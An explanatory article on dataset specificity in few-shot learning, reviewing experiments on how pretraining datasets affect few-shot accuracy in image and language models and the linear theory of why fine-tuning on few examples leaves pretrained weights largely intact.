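# Dataset specificity of pretrained models: how few-shot performance depends on the pretraining data

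## What does it mean for a few-shot model to depend on its pretraining data?

In few-shot learning, a model learns a new task from a handful of labelled examples, typically between 1 and 20 per class. Developers first pretrain most such models on a large dataset, often millions of images or a sizeable part of the text on the web, and the results on the new task may depend more on that dataset than on the labelled examples. Dataset specificity is the extent to which the results change when the pretraining dataset changes and everything else stays the same.

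### Pretraining and adaptation

The first stage of training is called pretraining, and the large dataset used for it is the pretraining dataset. The model is a neural network, a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network at a broad task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Zhao and Ting (2026) point out in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* that as the network learns this task, it also forms an internal description of its input, called a representation. This can be written as h = f(x), where x is the raw input (such as pixels) and h is a vector of numbers. The representation is the part that later tasks reuse.

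The later task is the target task. There are several ways to adapt a pretrained model to it, and three come up constantly:

- Full fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of the target task, and every weight may change.
- A linear probe leaves the pretrained weights frozen. It trains only a new last layer, which computes one weighted sum of the coordinates of h for each class and picks the class with the highest sum.
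- In-context learning changes no weights at all. The user puts the examples into the prompt of a language model, adds an unsolved case, and the model continues the text.

### A 5-way 1-shot test

The usual test for image models is n-way k-shot classification, which uses n classes and k labelled examples of each. Those n × k examples form the support set. The query set contains other examples of the same classes, with their labels withheld.

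In a 5-way 1-shot test, the model gets one labelled photograph from each of five classes, such as a canoe, a lynx, a teapot, a violin and a mushroom. These five photographs are the support set. A query might be another photograph of a canoe, taken from a different side and in different light, and the model has to choose among the five names. Guessing among n classes gives an accuracy of 1/n, here 20%. One such round is called an episode. Researchers run many episodes with different classes and pictures, and report the mean accuracy on the queries.

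What do the five photographs contribute? The method of Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, makes this easy to see. Their network turns every photograph into a vector, and the prediction for a query is a weighted vote of the support labels:

ŷ = Σᵢ a(x̂, xᵢ) yᵢ

Here x̂ is the query, xᵢ and yᵢ are the support photographs and their labels, and the weight a grows with the cosine similarity between the vectors for x̂ and xᵢ. The model predicts "canoe" if the query's vector is closer in direction to the labelled canoe's vector than to any of the other four. The labelled canoe supplies a name and a single point. The representation, learned in earlier training, places the second canoe near that point despite the new angle and light.

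Vinyals and colleagues also matched photographs from miniImageNet by their raw pixels, with no learned representation. The dataset has 100 classes of small colour photographs, 80 for training and 20 for testing. Pixel matching got 23.0% in the 5-way 1-shot test, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Matching by the features of a classifier trained on the 80 training classes got 36.6%, although the support photographs carried the same information in both cases.

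### The claim, and a way to measure the dependence

A good few-shot score usually travels with a claim: the model learned the new task from the k examples. To examine it, write the accuracy as a function of three things:

A(pretraining dataset, target task, k)

Let A(P, T, k) be the mean query accuracy of a model pretrained on dataset P and adapted to target task T with k examples per class. The network architecture, training method and adaptation method stay fixed. Dataset specificity, for a given T and k, is how much A varies with P. One simple measure is the gap between the highest and lowest values of A over a set of pretraining datasets.

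*Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) uses nearly the same quantity. It defines the gain from pretraining on source m as Acc(m, tgt) − Acc(∅, tgt), where Acc(m, tgt) is the accuracy on the target after that pretraining and Acc(∅, tgt) is the accuracy with no pretraining. The gain can be large even when specificity is zero, as it would be if every pretraining dataset raised accuracy by the same 30 points.

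Few-shot accuracy evidently depends on more than how close the pretraining dataset is to the target. In 20-way 5-shot tests on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, accuracy ranged from 45.5% to 72.6% depending on which other dataset was used for pretraining. Pretraining on Omniglot's own remaining characters gave 61.7%, so at least one other dataset produced better results than Omniglot itself.

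Changing only the pretraining data is harder than it looks. Vinyals and colleagues ran a second experiment on the full ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They removed 118 classes at random, trained a classifier on the rest, and used its features for 5-way 1-shot tests on the missing classes. Accuracy was 87.6%. When they instead removed the 118 classes of dogs and tested on dogs, accuracy was 59.8%. The 28-point gap does not isolate the effect of never having seen a dog, because the target task changed along with the pretraining dataset, and telling five breeds apart requires finer distinctions than telling a canoe from a teapot. (Raw-pixel matching did about equally well on both tasks, 42.0% and 41.4%, but it probably picks up colour and layout more than differences between breeds.) Keeping dogs as the target throughout would require a comparison with a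 network that had dogs in its training data. Such a network scored about 99%, but it had already learned those breeds from plentiful labelled photographs, so the test was no longer few-shot.

Comparisons between published models have a different problem, since such models rarely differ only in their data. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026), a ResNet-50, which is an older convolutional design, and a transformer trained to fill in hidden patches of images averaged 68.9% and 77.4% over ten target datasets after full fine-tuning. Both were pretrained on the same ImageNet images, so the 8.5-point gap did not come from a change of dataset. Anyone comparing two downloaded models with different pretraining data could easily mistake a similar gap for an effect of the data.

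The third argument, k, matters too. *The Role of Pre-Training Data in Transfer Learning* (Entezari et al., 2023) compared 7 pretraining datasets on 9 target datasets. The choice of pretraining dataset was essential when there were few target examples, and mattered less as their number grew. This fits the pattern Zhao and Ting describe, in which a pretrained model's lead over one trained from scratch is largest when labels are scarce and eventually disappears with enough labels. A is therefore likely to be most sensitive to its first argument in few-shot tests.

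### Four kinds of dependence

A large specificity shows that few-shot performance depends on the pretraining dataset, but not why. The reason matters because people mean different things by the few-shot claim. The practical claim is that the model does this task well when given k examples. The learning claim is that the model learned from the k examples to do something it could not do before. The general claim, which is the strongest, is that the model would do about as well from k examples on tasks unlike anything in its pretraining dataset.

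The most damaging possibility is contamination, meaning that the pretraining dataset contained the test items or labelled examples of the same task. A contaminated model can score well without learning the task from the k examples, which undercuts the learning claim and the general claim. If the test items themselves leaked, the leak also undercuts the practical claim, since the score may not hold for fresh queries. If the dataset contained only other examples of the task, the model may still serve its users well.

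In a milder case, the test domain or concept was common in the pretraining dataset. A birdwatcher who knows three hundred species can learn another from a single photograph, while a beginner sees only another small brown bird. The birdwatcher really does learn the new species, but this isn't evidence of a general ability to learn from few examples, because the same person has no such advantage with X-rays. Few-shot benchmarks can hide this dependence on prior experience. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues stress that a model tested on some bird species after pretraining on others has seen none of the test classes but has already learned the domain thoroughly.

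The model may also have learned a shortcut from its pretraining data, meaning a feature that predicts the label in that data but is not what the task is about. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background. If such a network is given one photograph of a van on a road and one of a tractor in a field, it may sort the queries by background and still score well. The learning claim then fails despite the high score, because the model has learned to tell roads from fields rather than vans from tractors. The practical claim fails as soon as the backgrounds change, for example when a tractor is on a road.

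Finally, the model may already have the skill, in which case the examples only indicate which skill to use. Suppose someone fluent in English and French receives a sheet with "cheese – fromage" on the first line and "bread –" on the second, and writes "pain". They already knew French, and the first line only showed them that the task was to translate. This counts against the learning claim, leaves the practical claim unaffected, and limits the general claim to skills acquired in pretraining. The survey of earlier work in *Beyond Prediction* (2026) distinguishes task recognition, in which a language model identifies a familiar task from the examples even when their labels are wrong, from task learning, in which it picks up a mapping from inputs to labels that pretraining did not supply.

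Pretraining is meant to help a model, so benefiting from it is not a fault. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a face recognition system trained on billions of people, which rarely encounters a truly unfamiliar face. Its owner has no reason to mind, but a problem arises when someone treats the system's score as evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar faces. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that unlimited experience can produce high skill at any number of tasks with little or no power to generalise, so a measure of intelligence has to control for experience and built-in knowledge. The dispute over few-shot models is likewise about what a score shows about new tasks, and a model's owner can be content with the score however that dispute is settled.

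### Where the question came from

Researchers worried about dataset bias before pretraining became common. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a car classifier on each of six collections of photographs. When tested on ImageNet, the classifier trained on ImageNet had an average precision of 57.4 (out of 100), while the five trained on other collections averaged 29.4, even though all six had learned the same category and most of the collections came from the internet. Torralba and Efros suspected several causes, including the keyword searches used to collect the photographs, photographers' habits, and labellers' differing definitions of categories. They also showed that a simple program could guess which dataset a photograph came from far more often than chance.

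Earlier classifiers learned directly from each dataset. Once pretraining became routine, the question of how a model depends on its data also applied to the pretraining data, which is not part of the target task. Later few-shot benchmarks, such as miniImageNet, mostly used different classes for training and testing but drew both from one collection. *Meta-Dataset* (2019) brought several collections together. Starting from ImageNet pretraining usually helped on targets that looked like ImageNet, but it could hurt performance on very different ones, such as Omniglot's characters and Quickdraw's sketches.

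Language models made the question famous. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that attempted tasks after seeing examples in its prompt, typically 10 to 100, with no fine-tuning. The title calls the models learners, but a footnote leaves open whether the model learns new tasks from the prompt or recognises patterns from training. The discussion of limitations describes a spectrum between the two. At one end, the training data contain examples just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognises a known task in a new format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill from scratch. Brown and colleagues thought that translation must be learned in pretraining, and that unscrambling words and using invented ones were more likely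 to be learned from scratch. They added that it is not clear what even humans learn from scratch.

In the same month, *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020) argued that this style of testing ignores how much data a model was pretrained on, and so favours models trained on several orders of magnitude more language than any person encounters.

GPT-3 is long out of date, but researchers are still studying the question. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but its large-scale experiments found only a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) concludes that in-context learning is more than memorisation of the training text but less than an independent symbolic algorithm.

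## Does few-shot accuracy change when only the pretraining dataset changes?

Few-shot accuracy does change, at least for image models of moderate size. The best-controlled evidence comes from Entezari et al., who trained more than 4,000 networks to compare seven pretraining datasets on nine target tasks. Comparisons of larger image models and of language models suggest the same, but the models compared usually differ in more than their pretraining dataset.

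### Seven collections of captioned images

The images came from Flickr (the YFCC dataset), Reddit (RedCaps), Wikipedia (WIT), the stock-photo agency Shutterstock, the Common Crawl web archive (LAION), and two collections of assorted web images called Conceptual Captions. For the main comparison, Entezari et al. used about 2.7 million images from each source, so dataset size could not explain the differences.

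Entezari et al. trained a ResNet-50 on each dataset with CLIP, a method OpenAI introduced in 2021 that trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and training moves an image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. They then fine-tuned all the weights of the image encoder on each target dataset, using 1, 5, 10 or 20 labelled images per class or the full training set. The target datasets included everyday objects, pets, textures, satellite images, wildlife-camera photographs and diseased cassava leaves.

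For each target T and number of examples k, they computed a relative gap:

gap(T, k) = (A_best − A_worst) / A_best

A_best and A_worst are the accuracies on a target after pretraining on the best and the worst dataset for that target. The relative gap is the measure of specificity from the previous section divided by A_best. Averaged over the targets, this gap was noticeable with 20 or fewer examples per class and much smaller with the full training sets.

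With full training sets, a network trained from scratch averaged 65.7%. Pretraining raised the average to 79.5% with the worst pretraining dataset for each target and 82.4% with the best. Because the worst and best datasets were chosen separately for each target, neither average describes a single pretrained network. Pretraining on any of these datasets therefore added at least 13.8 points on average, and choosing the best instead of the worst added another 2.9.

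The average hides some large differences. Full-data accuracies ranged only from 81.9% to 82.9% on photographs of everyday objects, but from 61.1% to 68.6% on a set of 47 textures, such as "bubbly" and "meshed". The texture set has far fewer images per class, so training on all of it is still fairly close to few-shot learning.

For every network and target, Entezari et al. tried many learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths, and kept the combination with the best accuracy on the test set. Someone with five photographs per class has no such test set to tune on. This tuning probably inflates the scores for all seven datasets, so the ranking is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

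### Why a dataset suits one task and not another

Shutterstock and LAION did well on most targets, but RedCaps was best for recognising breeds of cats and dogs. Entezari et al. examined the captions to find out why. "Cat" and "dog" were among the 20 most common words in a million RedCaps captions. Shutterstock, which was best for textures, had "pattern", "texture" and "background" near the top of its list. The Wikipedia captions often mentioned churches, stations, museums and counties, which hardly appear in the target tasks, and Wikipedia was usually the worst source.

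These explanations came after the results. Confirming the one for pets would require replacing the cats and dogs in RedCaps with other Reddit pictures and checking whether the advantage disappeared. The style of the captions, rather than their subjects, might also matter, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Entezari et al. repeated part of the comparison with SimCLR, which ignores captions and trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image. Shutterstock, RedCaps and Conceptual Captions still produced different few-shot accuracies, so some of the difference must come from the images.

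*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports an earlier comparison of this kind. One network was trained on a subset of YFCC and another on an equally large part of OpenAI's own dataset. Their averages over many targets were similar, both with a linear probe and with no labelled examples, but their results on some subjects differed. The YFCC network was better at birds and flowers, and the other at cars and pets. OpenAI's researchers speculated that each dataset had more pictures of the subjects it was good for, since photographers on Flickr like birds and flowers.

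Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found in *Quality Not Quantity* that combining two datasets did not preserve the strengths of each. They trained CLIP models on six of the same sources and tested them without labelled examples on ImageNet and four variants of it. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while RedCaps gave the most robust results on objects photographed from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. A half-and-half mixture of YFCC and LAION produced a model whose robustness lay between those of the two single-source models, even when the researchers used all 30 million images from both. A broad dataset can therefore be worse for a particular test than a narrower one that suits it better.

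### How much web data replaces ImageNet?

Entezari et al. also compared these loosely captioned images with ImageNet, whose 1.2 million training photographs have carefully checked class labels. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels beat a CLIP model trained on 15 million LAION images on five of six targets. On three of those five, the LAION model matched it only when the dataset grew to 2 billion images, roughly 2,000 times the size of ImageNet. On the other two, Caltech-101 (common objects) and the cat and dog breeds, the LAION model still did worse with 2 billion images. The result for breeds is probably due to ImageNet's many dog classes.

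The factor of 2,000 can't be attributed to the datasets alone, because the ImageNet network learned from labels while the LAION networks learned from captions, and the model trained on 2 billion images was a transformer rather than a ResNet-50. In a fairer comparison that used CLIP for both datasets, pretraining on nearly half a million ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr captions gave about the same few-shot accuracy as pretraining on a million LAION images. Few-shot accuracy rose a great deal when Entezari et al. instead captioned every ImageNet photograph "a photo of a" followed by the class name, but this also more than doubled the number of images, because many ImageNet photographs have no Flickr caption. Still, the accuracy of the captions seems to matter as well as the content of the images.

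Entezari et al. also report a null result. They took two published CLIP transformers, one trained on OpenAI's 400 million captioned images and one on 400 million from LAION, and fine-tuned them on three targets. Accuracy was nearly the same at every number of examples. They suggest this is because the two datasets are alike, which is plausible, since the makers of LAION used a CLIP model to select images from Common Crawl. Alternatively, both datasets may be so large that each covers the three targets well. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it shows that specificity depends on which datasets are compared.

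### Larger image models

*Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, by Luo and colleagues, compares ten pretrained models available for download on a benchmark called FewTrans, which draws 600 small tasks from each of ten target datasets. A task usually has 2 to 15 classes, with at most ten labelled images per class, and the number of images can differ between classes. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent after full fine-tuning, for four of the targets and for all ten.

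| Model | Pretraining data | Aircraft | Fungi | Plant Disease | Satellite images | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five newer ImageNet models | 1,000-class ImageNet | 52.3–57.7 | 60.7–62.9 | 84.2–86.3 | 86.4–89.1 | 77.4–78.0 |
| BiT-R101 | larger ImageNet, 14 million images | 57.5 | 67.9 | 91.1 | 87.0 | 79.5 |
| CLIP-base | 400 million captioned images | 78.8 | 54.8 | 77.2 | 88.5 | 82.7 |
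| CLIP-base, image encoder only | 400 million captioned images | 70.7 | 58.9 | 83.7 | 87.6 | 81.0 |
| DINOv2-small | 142 million selected images | 67.3 | 69.9 | 89.8 | 87.0 | 82.8 |
| DINOv2-base | 142 million selected images | 70.3 | 74.9 | 91.8 | 87.7 | 85.3 |

The first row is the most useful for separating the effect of data from that of method. Its five models have different architectures, and some learned from labels while others learned from images alone, yet their averages lie within 0.6 points of each other, less than the margin of error of about one point. (The row leaves out the older ResNet-50, which scored much lower because of its design and training rather than its data.) A change of method is therefore unlikely to explain DINOv2-base's lead of more than 7 points. Network size does not explain DINOv2's advantage either, because DINOv2-small beats the "base" models in the first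 row by about 5 points despite being smaller.

The remaining difference is the data, but the number of images and their content changed together. Size, which Luo and colleagues emphasise, does not predict the ranking by itself, since DINOv2-small matches CLIP-base with about a third as many images. Entezari et al. had already found differences between datasets of equal size, so content probably contributes here too. Results from the larger ImageNet also suggest this. Pretraining on it raised accuracy on fungi and plant diseases by about 5 points over the best of the five ImageNet models but did not change accuracy on aircraft, which should also have improved if more images of everything were the reason.

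On satellite images, every model in the table scored between 86.4% and 89.1%, even though the largest pretraining dataset was more than a hundred times the size of the smallest. But the scores for aircraft types span 26 points.

### CLIP's uneven results

CLIP beat the best of the five ImageNet models by 21 points on aircraft, but it scored about 6 points below the worst of them on fungi and 7 below on plant diseases. The low scores may not be due to its pretraining images, because CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of the written class names. The image encoder may be unable to distinguish two mushroom species, or the text encoder may have no useful vector for either Latin name.

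Luo and colleagues tested CLIP's image encoder separately by discarding the text encoder and fine-tuning the image encoder with an ordinary classification layer. Accuracy rose from 77.2% to 83.7% on plant diseases, close to the ImageNet models, and from 54.8% to 58.9% on fungi, so much of CLIP's deficit evidently came from the class names. When they kept both encoders but fine-tuned only the text encoder, accuracy on fungi reached 62.5%, level with the ImageNet models. On aircraft, discarding the text encoder lowered CLIP's accuracy from 78.8% to 70.7%. This was still 13 points above the best ImageNet model, so CLIP's image encoder had learned something about aircraft that ImageNet training did not provide.

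Luo and colleagues also scored the class names by how often their words appear in ordinary text. Fine-tuning tended to raise accuracy more on datasets with rarer names, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between word frequency and gain. Fungi have names such as *Agaricus cupreobrunneus*, while the plant diseases mostly combine ordinary words in unusual ways, as in "cedar apple rust leaf". The correlation is only suggestive because it rests on at most ten datasets. Frequency in ordinary text is also only a stand-in for frequency in CLIP's captions, which OpenAI has not released. Aircraft codes such as "A340-600", for example, are rare in ordinary prose, but people who post photographs of airliners probably write the type in the caption.

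CLIP can also classify from the names alone, before it has any labelled images of the target. This gives a rough idea of what the few examples add:

- On aircraft, accuracy was 69.2% without examples and 78.8% after fine-tuning. The score without examples was already higher than any of the ImageNet models reached with them.
- On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of everyday things, it rose from 92.9% to 94.9%.
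- On plant diseases it rose from 46.0% to 77.2%.

A score of 94.9% on CIFAR-100 is very weak evidence of learning from a few examples, because CLIP could do nearly all of the task beforehand. The plant disease results are better evidence, although the final score is lower. Even there, part of the gain comes from learning which names go with leaf patterns that CLIP could already distinguish.

### The luck of the draw

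Few-shot accuracy also depends on which fine-tuning examples are drawn, regardless of the pretraining dataset. Luo and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned DINOv2-small on satellite images, keeping the classes the same but changing the single example of each class. The 95% interval for accuracy ran from below 50% to above 80%. This spread of more than 30 points is larger than nearly every effect of the pretraining dataset described so far, so a comparison based on one draw, or on the three that are common in published work, could easily rank two datasets in the wrong order.

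Drawing 600 tasks reduces the uncertainty to about one point. Luo and colleagues tested every model on the same 600 tasks, so no model had an easier set.

Few-shot accuracy also depends on the fine-tuning settings. On one 1-shot task, accuracy ranged from about 20% to over 60% as the learning rates changed, and the best settings differed even between tasks with the same classes. With only one example per class, none can be held out to choose the settings. FewTrans therefore fine-tunes the model under a grid of settings, averages the resulting classifiers' class scores for each query, and picks the class with the highest average. With DINOv2-small on satellite images, nine individual settings gave accuracies between 42.5% and 71.0%, while averaging over the grid gave 70.7%. This is close to the best setting's accuracy and requires no test labels, which avoids the problem in Entezari et al.'s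 design.

### Swapping the text under a language model

For language models, the pretraining dataset can determine whether examples in the prompt help at all. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, trained a Korean model with 1.3 billion weights separately on seven kinds of text, keeping the vocabulary and the number of training steps the same. They put between 4 and 70 solved examples in the prompt. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the model trained on blogs was right 83.5% of the time. The model trained on news articles was right 50.7% of the time, about the same as always giving the more common answer. The blog collection was larger, but cutting each collection to 27 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) hardly changed the results. Accuracy was then 80.3% for blogs, 80.5% for comment threads, 50.6% for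 news and 49.9% for community forums.

Pretraining on text about the task's subject did not guarantee good few-shot performance. When sorting news headlines by topic with examples in the prompt, the news model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 14.4 out of 100, compared with 60.7 for the blog model. The news model scored 48.0 without examples, so it had evidently learned something about news topics, but the examples made it worse. Mixing sources sometimes helped. The encyclopedia model answered 0.7% of questions about Wikipedia passages exactly right, and a model trained on a question-and-answer website answered 4.9%, while a model trained on both answered 42.1%.

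When Shin and colleagues fine-tuned the models instead of prompting them, the differences became much smaller. The pattern is similar for images, where the choice of dataset matters most when the model can adapt least.

More recently, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, used one fixed recipe to train the same models on nine English datasets of the kind developers use. For three of the datasets, they trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on up to 1 trillion tokens. With ten examples in the prompt, these three models scored 60%, 47% and 23% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge where guessing gives 20%. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, all three scored between 78% and 80%, also with ten examples. With the model, recipe and number of examples held fixed, changing the dataset therefore had a large effect on CommonsenseQA accuracy but little effect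 on PIQA accuracy.

The likely reason is the format of the training text. Nemotron-CC-HQ, the dataset behind the 60% score, contains a substantial amount of text written as instructions or worked reasoning, as does MixtureVitae, another of the nine datasets. After 300 billion tokens, the model trained on MixtureVitae scored 49% on CommonsenseQA, while the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, scored 21%. Over the nine tests other than CommonsenseQA and the exam-style MMLU, the FineWeb-Edu model was ahead by 64% to 59%. MixtureVitae may mainly have made the model familiar with the kind of question in CommonsenseQA, so a developer who looked only at that test could wrongly conclude that the dataset had produced a much better few-shot learner.

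Even a tiny share of relevant text in pretraining can affect the result of later fine-tuning. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained small models on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million (0.1%) came from a target domain. The usual approach saves all the target text for the final stage. They also tried moving some of it to the earlier stage, keeping the total fixed, and mixing general web text into the final stage. They compared these schedules by estimating how much more target text the usual approach would need to reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error, on unseen target text.

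For instruction-following data, adding general text to the final stage had the same effect as using 2.06 times as much target text, and also moving some target text earlier in training raised this to 4.80 times. For mathematics the figures were 1.85 and 2.49. For computer code both were 1.53, so moving target text earlier gave no further gain. Four million tokens is far more than a handful of examples, and the models were too small for Kotha and Liang to measure accuracy on tasks. But the total amount of target text was the same throughout, so the gain from moving some of it earlier came from the change in timing.

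All these experiments used small language models. The largest model trained by Nezhurina and colleagues has about a hundredth as many weights as GPT-3, and *DataDecide* (2025), which compares 25 text datasets, stops at 1 billion weights. The results may not hold for larger models, because the ranking of datasets can change with scale. In Nezhurina and colleagues' tests, MixtureVitae ranked eighth of nine datasets with the smallest models and fourth with the largest, although the more conventional web datasets mostly kept their order. Cost is the main obstacle to larger tests. Kotha and Liang call pretraining at the scale of the leading models prohibitively expensive, and when they moved to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, they could change only the fine-tuning data.

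## Why do a few examples leave so much of the pretrained model in place?

Fine-tuning changes weights to reduce errors on the target examples, and a few examples can correct only a few kinds of error. In a linear model, we can derive exactly which part of the pretrained weights stays unchanged. That result doesn't carry over to deep networks, but the features and skills they acquired in pretraining still largely determine what they learn from a few examples.

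### Weights that the examples cannot reach

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear model to explain why a pretrained model's biases might persist. The model predicts f(x) = w · x, meaning that it multiplies each feature of the input x by a weight and adds up the results. Pretraining has produced the weights w_pre. Fine-tuning starts from these and runs gradient descent on n target examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ. For the squared loss ½(w · xᵢ − yᵢ)², the gradient is

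∇ℓ = (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The part in brackets is a single number, the prediction error. Each step therefore adds some multiple of an example to the weights, and after any number of steps

w = w_pre + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

for some numbers c₁ to cₙ. Now take a direction v that is perpendicular to every example, so that v · xᵢ = 0 for all of them. Then w · v = w_pre · v, which means that the model responds to v exactly as it did before fine-tuning. Training for longer on the same examples makes no difference.

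The same holds for logistic loss, which is more common in classification. Its gradient is (σ(w · xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ, where σ maps the prediction to a number between 0 and 1. The number in brackets is different, but it still multiplies xᵢ.

Suppose a model has three features with pretrained weights (1, 0, 2). The third feature is a shortcut, such as a watermark that appeared with high labels in the pretraining data but has nothing to do with the target task. The first target example is (1, 1, 0), with a label of 3. The model predicts 1, and adding the example to the weights corrects the error, giving (2, 1, 2). The watermark's weight is still 2 because the example had no watermark.

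A second example, (1, 1, 1), also has a label of 3 but has the watermark. Fine-tuning on both examples can add three times the first and subtract twice the second. This turns (1, 0, 2) into (2, 1, 0), which fits both.

| Weights | Prediction for (1, 1, 0) | Prediction for (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained: (1, 0, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned on the first example: (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 5 |
| Fine-tuned on both: (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |

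The pretrained model happened to be right about the second example, so fitting only the first one made it worse there.

Pretraining still affects predictions after the two examples have removed the shortcut. The first two features always occur together, so the examples don't determine how much each contributes. A model with pretrained weights of (0, 1, 2) would end up at (1, 2, 0) and fit both examples as well as the first model does. For the query (1, 0, 0), it would predict 1 while the first model predicts 2, a difference due entirely to pretraining.

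Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, give the general formula for squared loss. They assume that there are fewer examples than features, that some weights w* produce the labels without noise, and that fine-tuning fits the examples exactly. The fine-tuned weights are then

w = P⊥ w_pre + P∥ w*

P∥ keeps the part of a vector that some combination of the examples can produce (their span), and P⊥ keeps the rest. The error on a new input x is x · P⊥(w* − w_pre), so it depends only on how the pretrained weights differ from the correct ones outside the span and on whether x has a component in those directions. A leftover shortcut therefore causes no error on queries without the shortcut feature, and a test set from the same source as the support set may not reveal it.

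Shachaf and colleagues also ran a simulation with 1,000 features, in which the target data varied much more in 50 directions than in the rest. With very few examples, wrong pretrained weights added more error in those 50 directions than elsewhere. Fine-tuning also needed fewer examples to correct the weights in those directions, and the error fell to zero with well under 1,000 examples.

Few-shot tests are far from that point, because n examples span at most n directions. A ResNet-50's representation has 2,048 dimensions, and the five support examples in a 5-way 1-shot test span at most five directions in it.

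A linear probe is a slightly different case, since its last layer is new and has no pretrained weights to preserve. If that layer starts at zero, the same algebra makes the weights for each class a combination of the support representations h₁ to hₙ. The score of a query with representation h is then

c₁(h₁ · h) + … + cₙ(hₙ · h)

As in Vinyals and colleagues' weighted vote, the similarities hᵢ · h come from the representation, and the labels affect only the coefficients c.

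### Where the linear argument weakens

With enough varied examples, the span covers every direction. Under squared loss, the pretrained weights then no longer affect the result.

Weight decay also weakens the argument. At each step, it multiplies every weight, including those the examples cannot reach, by a number slightly below 1. But the effect can be very slow. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.0001, the watermark's weight of 2 would still be 1.9998 after 1,000 steps. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately, can also move the weights out of the span.

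Full fine-tuning of a deep network is the most important exception. Each layer's weights still change only along the inputs that reach that layer. But a single image or sentence produces many inputs to each layer, one for each patch or token, and these inputs shift as the earlier layers change. So the network's response to a feature can change even if no example contains that feature.

Stacking linear layers changes the result. Shachaf and colleagues found that depth tends to cancel differences in scale between the old task and the new one. *Features are fate* (2024) derives the expected error of deep linear networks after full fine-tuning. In some conditions, the fine-tuned network does not depend on the pretrained weights at all. In others, the pretrained weights bias it towards the original task, which helps if the two tasks are similar enough (cos θ above 1/2, where θ is the angle between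 them) and does harm otherwise.

Theory therefore doesn't settle how much of a real network survives fine-tuning, but measurements suggest that a great deal does. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix into directions, called singular vectors, and the strength of each direction. Across vision and language models, the strongest directions hardly rotated during fine-tuning. In BERT, an older language model, replacing the strongest fine-tuned directions with the original pretrained ones barely changed performance. Replacing them with random directions made it much worse, so the pretrained directions contributed to performance.

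This stability arose mainly because fine-tuning changed the weights little compared with their original size. Large changes were mostly along directions that were already strong. Networks pretrained on larger datasets also had more stable directions when trained on new data. These were not few-shot experiments, and BERT's target tasks have large training sets. A handful of examples would probably disturb the pretrained directions even less, although Yu and colleagues did not test this. In the image experiments of Salman and colleagues, biases also persisted under full fine-tuning, though less strongly than with a linear probe.

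### When several features fit the examples

A few examples rarely determine what should change in a pretrained model, even if fine-tuning can change every weight. For instance, a van on a road and a tractor in a field differ in both vehicle and background. A classifier could use either difference to tell them apart, and its choice depends partly on how prominent each is in the pretrained representation.

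Luo, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, illustrate this with two classes and two features. The first feature averages −1 in one class and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The second averages −10 and 10, with a standard deviation of 10. They measure the importance of a feature by the distance between its class means relative to its spread:

ω = |μ₁ − μ₂| / (σ₁ + σ₂)

This gives 1.67 for the first feature and 1 for the second, so the first separates the classes better. But the second feature has much larger values, so it dominates any comparison between a query and the labelled examples. With one example per class, accuracy was 90.8% using the first feature alone and 75.9% using both. With 500 examples per class, a linear probe could learn how unreliable the second feature was, and including it raised accuracy from 95.2% to 97.4%.

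Pretrained networks behave similarly. Luo and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on 5-way 1-shot tasks with photographs of aircraft, using a linear probe. Keeping only the most important 5% or so of the representation's coordinates reduced the error from 56.9% to 50.9%, and keeping only about 1% worked as well as keeping them all. More than 85% of the coordinates were among the ten most important for at least one pair of aircraft types, but only about 1% were ever among the ten largest in average size, and most of these were unimportant for most pairs. The representation gave the most weight to features of little use for telling aircraft apart. With dozens of examples per class, dropping coordinates no longer helped.

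An ordinary user can't get the 6-point improvement, because Luo and colleagues ranked the coordinates using far more labelled data than the support set contains. Rankings estimated from a few examples did not reliably identify the harmful coordinates. A more practical method, rescaling coordinates using estimates from randomly cropped copies of the support images, raised accuracy on most datasets, by several points at best.

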